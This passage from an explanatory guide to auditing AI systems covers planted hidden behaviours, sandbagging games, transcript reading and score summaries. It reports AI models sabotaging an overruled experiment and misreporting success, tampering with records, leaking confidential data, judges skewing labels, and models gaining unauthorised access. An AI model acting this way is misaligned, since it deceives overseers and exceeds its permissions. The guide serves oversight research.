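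Even ordinary chat in this experiment included setting a system prompt, which users of a vendor's finished product usually cannot do. The other tools require an API, the interface through which programmers send inputs to a model, and not every API supports them. In late 2025, Li and colleagues could prefill answers through Anthropic's API but not through OpenAI's. An overseer with only a chat window therefore cannot expect success rates above 50 per cent. The only version of the method such an overseer could use is to have a second model write varied questions for ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this version, so nobody knows how much of the improvement it would bring.

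Success also depended on how the models had been trained. The easiest to audit had learned their hidden behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on these models. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

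The same difference appears in the results for the best tool, text completion with a second model. It succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs overall, but in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups that had learned from descriptions. Its average on the two groups that had learned from conversations must therefore have been about 31 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which group is most like the models that companies will need to audit in future.

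These figures don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. An agent that always makes ten guesses would report ten faults in a sound model, so an overseer should treat anything questioning turns up as a suspicion to test.

### Which behaviours ordinary chat finds

The agent did 64 ordinary-chat runs for each behaviour, 16 on each of four models. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of the 64 runs for that behaviour. It also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. Models with these habits show them in ordinary answers, so the agent could find them without the model admitting to them.

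The AI auditor did much worse with behaviours that appear only in particular situations. It found deference to users who are wrong in 17 of 64 runs. With summaries of another AI auditor's conversations, it found this in 41 runs, but its success rate across all behaviours fell to 30.9 per cent. It found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on a model from the easiest group.

General questions fail most clearly on the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers, because it behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely identified the behaviour through ordinary chat. With user sampling and a second model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included such people. The agent then posed as staff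 of different AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently.

Anyone could run the last step, a paired test, from a chat window. The agent had lacked only the idea of mentioning Anthropic. An overseer of a commercial chatbot could try naming those with the most to gain from special treatment, such as the vendor, its investors, its competitors and the regulator.

Even with evidence in hand, the agent did not always find the right idea. Some of the models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely reproduces the expected test results. One tool pointed directly to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also neglected tools that could have helped, and never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A human panel could easily make the same mistakes,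 for instance by noting a strange answer and moving on to the next question. It helps to write down at least one possible explanation for each strange answer and a follow-up question that would test it.

### Questioning compared with looking inside

Five of the twelve additional tools needed white-box access, and researchers developed them partly to uncover what a model would not disclose. None of them matched the three best black-box tools. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with ordinary chat. One tool, which pushes the activations towards honesty, reduced success across all the models to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

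White-box tools helped with some behaviours. On the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model raised the agent's successful runs from one to eight out of 16, and a tool that describes activations in words raised them to 14. But prefilling and text completion with a second model each reached 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to withstand questions and prefilled answers but did nothing to make their internals harder to read, which should have favoured the white-box tools. This makes the result more encouraging for overseers without interpretability tools, because it suggests that they are not missing much at present.

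One objection is that the result applies only to the particular tools tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version of the honesty tool, with which the investigator found between 83 and 91 per cent of the planted behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. These figures are for the models that had learned from written descriptions. The best black-box tool had already reached 83 to 87 per cent on those models, so the new tool performs about as well. The improved tool has not been tested on the harder models.

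Another objection is that questioning may do well in such comparisons only because the models readily reveal their hidden behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. It trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to explain a false one, and some learned no explanation. One AI model then saw ten decisions and tried to work out the rule, and another used that guess to predict further decisions.

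| What the model learned to explain | Correct predictions from decisions alone | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The margins of error are a little over two points, so questioning worked at least as well as the best white-box tool when the explanations were true. When the explanations were false, they did more harm than good. Even then, the only white-box tools that reliably helped were those that measure how strongly each part of the input influences the decision.

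Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I / 2)

The gain is how much the tool raises the best achievable share of correct predictions for someone who already has the model's decisions and its explanation. I is the extra information the tool provides about the model's next decision, on a scale where a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most five percentage points. If the decisions and the explanation already contain everything the tool could reveal, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. White-box access is therefore most valuable when a model's explanation is poor or false, which an overseer usually cannot tell from its answers.

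The experiment also shows that ten answers reveal little about a complicated rule. For the models with no explanation, predictions from the decisions alone were 94.4 per cent correct when the rule used one fact but only 57.2 per cent when it used four, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

### Why planted faults may mislead

Both sets of results come from models with planted faults. The training that plants a fault can leave the traces that Sheshadri and colleagues warn about, and it can also damage a model in ways that make questioning harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to 46.7 per cent. One of them, trained to reply with a single "yes"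 or "no", gave no reason when asked for one. Questioning would fail on such a model, but few companies would sell a chatbot that responds this way.

The damage may affect white-box tools too. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. One interpretability tool, which translates activations into likely words, helped more to uncover a model's rule when the model had regained more of its general abilities. The present comparisons may therefore underrate both white-box tools and questioning, but this correlation doesn't show that white-box tools would beat questioning on undamaged models.

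Errors in making the models can also distort the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in the training data had caused some of their models to add an invented user reply to the end of their answers. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

Natural faults can be as well hidden as planted ones. Kane and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Their test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, and only a large automated search had found prompts that triggered it. A few natural examples cannot settle how well AuditBench's figures apply to commercial models, so an overseer should use those figures to identify promising methods and behaviours, but not expect the same success rates.

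*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) reports that models can follow instructions to mislead both black-box and white-box audits, so neither kind of access guarantees an accurate result.

### Training models to admit hidden aims

If questioning works best on models that explain themselves truthfully, developers could try to train models to do so. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, each containing a school-level factual question, the model's answer, and a truthful statement of whether that answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, and none of the exchanges mentioned secret aims.

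The researchers then gave the trained model the four tasks with secret aims and asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of admissions that were true, and R is the share of cases with a secret aim in which the model admitted it. The trained model scored 0.98 out of a possible 1, and the original model scored 0. The trained model claimed to have a secret aim in no more than 1 per cent of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

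Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved gradually to open ones, because the model tended to stand by its earlier honest answer. Without the multiple-choice opening, it denied more. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about openness or following the rules, partly because some of the secret aims were improper without being obviously harmful. These findings come from a model trained to confess, but an overseer can easily try the same order of questions on an ordinary model.

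The main limitation is that the secret aims were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model that has picked up a habit in training may be unable to describe it. The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it, down from 72 per cent of the time to 61. The order to keep the aim secret was in the system prompt too, so some of the confessions may reflect disobedience more than honesty, though Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. The confessions also describe what the model was told to do, whether or not it succeeded.

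Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied habits that models acquire in training. They trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to make each model describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to models it had never been trained on. On an earlier version of AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. Attaching an adapter requires access to the weights, so this result also suggests that white-box access can make questioning more effective.

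The adapter's reports were incomplete and often wrong. One test model had learned 52 habits that all served to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of these habits, compared with two without it, but never their shared aim. For two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned something like sandbagging, as did 15.8 per cent of the answers from comparable models that did not sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often falsely reports behaviours similar to those in its training. Its reports can suggest where to look, but an overseer who receives one from a developer should ask what evidence from the model's behaviour supports it.

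### Knowing where to look

The agent that investigated the model with a preference for Anthropic's researchers needed one fact, the company's name. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much such facts help. They trained models to secretly favour one politician in narrow circumstances, then questioned them with prompts that reflected different amounts of knowledge. They collected 30 answers for each model and questioning technique.

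The questioning techniques detected nothing when the prompts reflected only the knowledge that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they drew on the circumstances in which the loyalty showed itself. When the prompts named the politician, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers from the three main models (at most five answers in 30). On models whose training data contained a smaller share of examples of the loyalty, no technique exposed it in more than one answer in 30. In this experiment, knowing who benefited from the loyalty helped more than knowing when it appeared, but questioning still usually failed to expose it.

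*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that included hints. In each round, one group of researchers prepared two similar models, only one of which had a fault, and another group had to identify the faulty one. The hints imitated what might reach an auditor in real life. In one round, the hint was a news headline about a company collecting users' data without permission. In another, it was a suggestion to ask for a story about a person with cancer. One of the models was more likely to give such stories a happy ending, because its training had taught it that incurable diseases have cures.

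Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective audits of language models need some hint about where to look. Their evidence is suggestive but limited, because only four of the six rounds involved language models and no second team attempted the same rounds without hints. The auditors also extracted the model's secret instructions without using the hint in the round with the headline, and never worked out the full fault in the round about cancer, even with the hint.

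A tester who can fine-tune the model and suspects a particular behaviour can use a method that Kane and colleagues propose. The tester trains the model briefly on examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency learns it more readily. With 5 per cent of these weights free to change, Qwen's score for claiming to have run code reached 64 per cent of its score with all of them free. For two behaviours it was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

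The tester has to name a behaviour to look for but does not need to know what triggers it. An approximate guess can be enough. For example, the researchers tested the AuditBench model sceptical of AI laws using examples that dismissed companies' internal safety checks. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

User complaints and tips from insiders are the easiest sources of such hints. Suppose the hospital's chatbot recommends an expensive private clinic in one conversation out of 200. A panel that holds 100 conversations on assorted subjects has a 39 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If complaints show that it happens mainly when people ask about back pain, and in one in five of those conversations, the panel has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it in ten conversations about back pain.

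The board should therefore collect complaints before it starts testing. For each one, it should record who was asking, what they asked, what seemed wrong and who would gain from the answer. Lamerton and Roger found that knowing who would gain was the most useful of these facts. It is also the hardest to guess from outside, but a former employee of the vendor might be able to supply it.

Lay testers can contribute by reporting odd behaviour, which specialists or a second AI model can then turn into a large set of varied questions. Park and colleagues' students seldom found faults in the shopping assistant, while the disabled people who recognised stereotypes in generated pictures knew from their own lives what to look for. A board may therefore learn more by asking patients and staff what has already struck them as odd than by asking them to spend an afternoon trying to make the chatbot fail.

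A hint can also mislead an overseer. When Lamerton and Roger's AI auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it got answers that looked loyal in 40 per cent of its audits of the smallest trained model and in 70 per cent of its audits of the same model without the training. The overseer should put the same pointed questions to a model that nobody suspects. If both models give the suspicious answer about equally often, the questions probably produced it.

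## Reading red-team transcripts

Many overseers read transcripts of other people's tests instead of questioning a model themselves. A transcript is a full record of the exchange between a tester and the model, and the overseer has to decide what it shows. A chat may take a minute to read. When the model works as an agent, the transcript also contains the commands it issued, their results and often its reasoning, and it can run to many pages.

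Suppose the vendor of the hospital's chatbot sends the board twelve transcripts in which the chatbot handles difficult patients well. A week later, a journalist sends one in which it tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner. The board should put the vendor's transcripts and the journalist's through the same steps.

### A reading procedure

Before reading any transcripts, the board should ask how many the testers produced and how they chose the ones they sent. Twelve good transcripts out of twelve are much better evidence than the best twelve out of 3,000. A single bad transcript can mislead just as easily. Taylor and colleagues report that, in the sandbagging game, an automated search found a transcript in which a model playing noughts and crosses spoke as a character called Stein, who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. It was the only such transcript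 among 3,200. Anyone who saw only that one would badly misjudge how the model usually plays. Someone who read twelve at random would have had about a 1 in 270 chance of seeing it. The team that made the model had not known about the behaviour, and Taylor and colleagues accept that the model may not have been entirely sound.

Next, the board should ask for a numbered list of all the transcripts and pick some at random to read. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers from academic and industrial research spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript of AI agents doing industrial tasks. At that rate, 30 transcripts take about five hours. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) warns that a thorough review of even one transcript can require extensive research, and is often feasible only with help from an AI model. A nurse will spot a dangerous dose at once, but somebody has to look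 up whether a study the chatbot cites exists.

The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* first read the task and noted the number of steps. They then checked at each step whether the agent's reasoning, action and result were consistent with one another. They did not treat a failed task as proof that the agent had made something up. They compared their findings with an AI model's verdict on the same transcript only at the end. A panel should follow the same order, because people who already know the verdict tend to find reasons for it.

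Readers also need a written definition of what they are looking for. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) told its annotators to call a response deceptive if it gave a misleading impression, even if every statement in it was true. It told them not to guess at the model's intentions and let them answer "unclear". The hospital board could define a failure as any answer that would give a patient the wrong idea of how soon to see a doctor.

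Definitions written for each case may help readers agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators who had such definitions gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 agent transcripts. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), three annotators with detailed criteria were unanimous in 70.5 per cent of 166 cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and three people agree less often than two. Somebody should also check transcripts that an automatic grader has flagged. In the second study, the annotators confirmed harmful behaviour by majority vote in 79.5 per cent of the flagged cases, so about one in five was a false alarm.

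Readers can measure how often they raise false alarms by mixing in transcripts from a model known to be sound. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did something similar with 30 failed agent runs and ten successful ones. A person with a software engineering background, who did not know which runs had failed, flagged none of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also flagged none of them, but it found no mistake in more than a third of the failed runs. One reader and ten successful runs prove little about readers in general, but any panel can copy the method. A colleague could put the same patient questions to a chatbot that the hospital has used for years without trouble, remove the names, and shuffle the two sets of transcripts together.

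The board should then read the tester's side of the exchange, including the system prompt. If the journalist had told the chatbot to play a reckless doctor in a film script, its advice about the blood thinner would be weak evidence of what patients normally hear. If the journalist had asked three times after it refused, the transcript would matter more, because anxious patients do that too. The board can repeat the conversation without the role-play or repeated requests and see whether the chatbot still gives the bad advice.

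Finally, someone should rerun the same conversation from the start, ideally 20 times. A model that answers badly in one run out of 20 calls for a different decision than one that does so in 15, and overseers can't tell which they have from a single transcript.

### How expert readers lost the sandbagging game

Even specialists who follow most of these steps can badly misjudge a model. In the sandbagging game, published in December 2025, the detecting team spent its 160 person-hours mainly on transcripts and prompts, using search software and a reference model that it knew to be sound. It estimated the probability that each of the five models was sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models.

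| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound, but piled up double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |

The rules required a confidence of at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model and no more than 50 per cent for a sound one, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence to win. Its figures are better read as verdicts. In the first phase, only the verdict on Oak was right. In the second, two of the five verdicts were right. The team correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as sound, but wrongly judged Oak to be sound.

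Yew is the clearest example of how suspicion arose. It was a copy of the sound reference model with extra layers that only made it look about nine times as large, so it behaved just as the reference model did. The team still found its behaviour suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed. They expected a model of that size to do better, and thought it was pretending to be weak when its weakness was ordinary.

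Baobab's odd habits had a similar effect. An AI agent the team used to read transcripts pointed to impossible sums in Baobab's answers, such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9. It also noted that Baobab had scored 49.9 per cent on a science test, and suggested the model might have aimed for a score that was not suspiciously low or high. By that reasoning, almost any score would look suspicious.

Cedar drew no such suspicion, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. One question listed some furniture and some musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. Cedar gave the trombones a single line and answered 8 instead of 11. The reference model answered 6. Nothing in Cedar's answer suggested that it could have counted correctly. Overseers can see from a transcript what a model did, but to detect sandbagging they also need to know what it could have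 done.

Even the team's correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence. Oak sandbagged only on computer-security challenges, where it kept making faulty tool calls. The team noticed these calls but became only moderately more suspicious, because the reference model made similar mistakes. After a change of prompt raised Oak's score on the challenges by eight percentage points, the team put the probability of sandbagging on them at 75 per cent. It gave a higher probability, 92 per cent, for a general reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

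Reading had worked much better in a trial game with five other models, two of which sandbagged. That game was easier because the sound models had no odd habits and the team that prepared the sandbagging models made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging. In 40 person-hours, the detecting team reached 91 per cent for one sandbagging model, because some of its errors were hard to explain as accidents, such as leaving the last row off a table and rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The team reached only 49 per cent for the other, even though it had said that ice is a mixture of gases. It gave the sound models 15, 15 and 30 per cent.

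A sound model can produce a high count of suspicious transcripts. In the trial, the search software found the most hits, 73, in a sound model, and the team avoided a false alarm because people read the transcripts and saw that the model kept leaving brackets unclosed. Such software can also perform better in validation than in use. One of the team's scanners had caught 84 per cent of test cases, but those came from models instructed to sandbag, and the scanner didn't expose Cedar.

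Taylor and colleagues set clear limits on what the game can show. One team examined only ten models, so the results do not give a detection rate. The faults were planted, so the models did not need to work out when to underperform. A model that did might reveal this in its written reasoning. The game also tested whether readers could find concealed ability, not concealed aims. A chatbot with a concealed aim of favouring one clinic has to name the clinic at some point, so a reader would at least have something to notice.

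The rules made the task harder by preventing the team from comparing a model with the one it was made from, a comparison overseers can sometimes make. After the game, the researchers found that trying different prompts generally did raise the sandbagging models' scores by more than those of their originals. Comparison with the unrelated reference model had been misleading because different models respond to different prompts. The hospital board, when choosing a sound model for comparison, is therefore likely to find the previous version of the same chatbot more useful than a rival product.

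### What a suspicion is worth

The value of a reader's suspicion also depends on how common faulty models are. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are faulty, and that a reader flags 80 per cent of the faulty ones and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, ten are faulty and the reader flags eight of them. The reader also flags 27 of the 90 sound models. Only eight of the 35 flagged models are faulty:

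P(faulty | flagged) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

The flag raises the probability of a fault from 10 to 23 per cent, but a flagged model is still probably sound. Of the 65 models that the reader passes, two are faulty, or about 3 per cent.

Raising fewer false alarms would help this reader more than catching more faulty models. If the reader caught every faulty model but still flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones, 27 per cent of flagged models would be faulty. If the reader still caught 80 per cent of the faulty models but flagged only 10 per cent of the sound ones, 47 per cent of flagged models would be faulty. This is a good reason to practise on transcripts from sound models, where a reader can learn how much oddness is normal.

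A second reader helps if the two make different mistakes. When both flag a model and their errors are independent, the probability of a fault rises to 44 per cent. But if both readers distrust double negatives, they will wrongly flag the same models, and the second opinion adds little.

Nobody knows what share of commercial models has a serious hidden fault, so the 10 per cent is a guess, and other evidence can change it. If patients' complaints had already led the board to put the probability of a fault at 50 per cent, a flag from the same reader would raise it to 73 per cent.

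The detecting team did worse than this imaginary reader. Across the trial and the first phase of the final game, taking 90 per cent as a flag, it flagged two of four sandbagging models and three of six sound ones. If those proportions held generally, a flag would carry no information about whether a model was sandbagging. Ten models are far too few to establish that, and the two games differed in difficulty, but the results give no reason to assume that expert suspicion is reliable.

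### People with only a few minutes

Most people who judge AI output have much less time than those specialists. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested such people on models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The worry was that a model might learn to seem right instead of being right.

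Wen and colleagues compared how often people accepted wrong output before and after the models had received the training. For one task, they recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a short program worked, and could run it.

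| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong output accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but in the first condition people's overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. People used the full three minutes both times, so they had not become careless. The trained models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

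The cause of the effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model that scored the arguments never saw the passages. With this setup, a model can improve its score only by sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three conditions, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the sign of deception disappeared.

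Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does not undermine its main lesson for overseers, which is that people given three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers that came with polished arguments. The study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces such arguments, although Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible. The models were also small and dated from 2023, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current products.

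A later study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), found a similar effect for explanations. Paid participants each judged eight AI answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted more answers, including wrong ones, when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Each group had 25 people, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

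Studying labelled examples may not help much either. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) asked people to read models' reasoning and predict whether the final answer would be misaligned. The group that first received labelled examples was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the group without them, and its members agreed with one another less. One person studied the examples for over an hour and still found no consistent strategy. Another estimated that reading all 100 examples would take at least 12 hours.

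None of these studies asked people to read a set of transcripts and decide whether the model behind them was faulty. They do suggest an easy precaution. The nurses on the hospital's panel should read the patient's question and write down their own advice before looking at the chatbot's, because a fluent argument makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Overseers also don't have to keep to a three-minute limit, and they can check a quoted source before they let it persuade them.

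### How far one striking transcript should count

The most alarming transcripts usually come from people who were searching for them. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, wrote scenarios in which an AI agent might do harm. They used Petri, an AI auditor, to simulate the people and computer systems around the agent. They read the results, revised the scenarios, and published the transcripts with the most compelling evidence of harmful behaviour. These transcripts show what a determined search can find. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the researchers then ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

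In the first case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project. It objected to an experiment that would alter how a model reports on itself, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, let it run for three hours, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the leader asked whether the summary had left anything out. Someone who read only Gemini's status report would have seen a routine job, because the evidence was in its commands and written reasoning.

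Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of the 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 34 to 74 per cent. They caution that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. They also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so other models might fail in a version adapted to them. Gemini said in 12 of the runs that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

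In the second case, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional founder close his company. The founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's list of assets. In another, it refused to send the investors a misleading notice, and in a third, it warned them from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A reader who saw only one of these transcripts could conclude that the model hides misconduct, refuses to take part in it, or reports it. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs. Among the other models, the count ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 20 for DeepSeek V4.

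The third case shows how much depends on the tester's script. Claude Opus 4.5, as an office assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, believed that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. After managers dismissed the concern, it helped a frightened employee raise the matter with outside researchers. Under the script, the AI auditor could not suggest a leak, but the assistant could see an outside channel where it was blocked from posting. Opus 4.5 itself disclosed confidential information in none of the 20 runs of the final version, but did so more often in earlier versions, in which the employee was more active. Lynch and colleagues could not count how often it coached the employee, because they lack a reliable automatic way to recognise coaching. The transcript therefore shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs.

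Counts can mislead too, if the AI judge doing the counting has a stake in the result. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4 per cent of the time when told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, and 3.3 per cent of the time when told that a "yes" would. GPT-5.5 and three models from other companies were wrong between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent of the time when told that a "no" would have this effect, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially inclined to defend.

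A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the errors. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, but mostly because the model stopped giving a usable label. An overseer who receives counts from an AI judge should therefore ask what the judge was told about how its labels would be used, how many transcripts it left unlabelled, and whether a person checked a sample.

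Even an accurate count applies only to its scenario. To judge a deployment, the overseer also has to estimate how often a similar situation will arise there. Suppose the hospital expects an agent that can edit patient records to carry out 50,000 tasks a year. If one task in 10,000 put the agent in a conflict like Gemini's, there would be five such conflicts a year, and at Gemini's rate of 11 in 20, about three hidden interventions, or between two and four given the margin of error. If only one task in a million did so, the hospital could expect one hidden intervention about every 36 years. The frequency of the situation is much less certain than the rate in the experiment, and running the same scenario more times would not help to estimate it.

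The Gemini transcript should change the board's judgement of the present chatbot very little, because the chatbot can only write to patients and has no files to replace. The transcript would become relevant if the vendor proposed letting the chatbot change appointments or records, and the reasonable response then would be to demand a safeguard before considering a ban. The hospital would need a log that records every change and that the agent cannot edit, and a person who regularly compares the log with the agent's own reports. Asking the agent what it did would not be enough. In another run, Gemini invented the measurements its colleagues expected, and the project leader found out only by comparing the files directly.

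## Reading summaries, scores and reports

Most overseers never see the transcripts. They receive a behavioural summary, which condenses many transcripts or tests into a score or an account written by a person or a model. One example is the page of scores that the hospital board gets from its vendor. To judge that page, the board needs to know how thousands of conversations became a few numbers, because each step loses information.

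### How conversations become a score

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside account of the method Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes the usual steps. People wrote roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions. An investigator agent then held 2,300 sessions with the model, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the model called. Another AI model, the judge, scored the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions of safety, honesty and character.

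If the judge scores every session on every dimension, it makes about 69,000 judgements, but readers see about 30 averages, or even less. The opening summary of a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, may reduce a whole audit to a phrase. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sums up its audit as "a slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour compared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

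A score can reflect only the faults that the test scenarios bring out. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the standard scenarios of the testing tool Petri mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage. A chatbot that would never sabotage anything could do well on them even if it tells patients what they hope to hear.

The model judging a transcript may also be too lenient. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. An overseer should ask which model did the grading and whether it was made by the same company as the model being tested.

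Averaging hides rare, serious failures. Suppose a judge scores 2,300 conversations from 1 (harmless) to 10 (dangerous). In five of them, the chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a vital medicine. The judge gives those five a 10 and the rest a 1, so the average is 1.02. A second chatbot would get the same average if it were slightly rude in 45 conversations, each scored 2, and harmless in the rest. The board should ask how many conversations scored above a set limit, and read the worst of them.

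Keeping only the worst conversations hides faults that are common but mild. For example, a chatbot that mentions one pharmacy chain a little too often may never produce a conversation that looks alarming on its own.

A search can also miss whole batches of transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later reported in an assessment that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Before the fourth incident came to light, a careful reader of the July disclosure would have believed there were three.

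### What summaries did to an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether summaries help an investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. They ran Petri on each of the 56 AuditBench models, using 106 opening instructions, and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. Their investigator agent could read summaries of all 50, open any transcript in full, and still question the model. It did slightly worse than when it could only chat with the model.

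| Planted behaviour | Found with ordinary chat | Found with summaries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Strong concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

The overall gap is small, and a different choice of behaviours could have reversed it. The two large changes are more informative. Petri holds long conversations, which bring out deference better than the single questions the agent tended to ask. The agent usually found the concern for animals by asking questions, and it asked far fewer when it had summaries to read.

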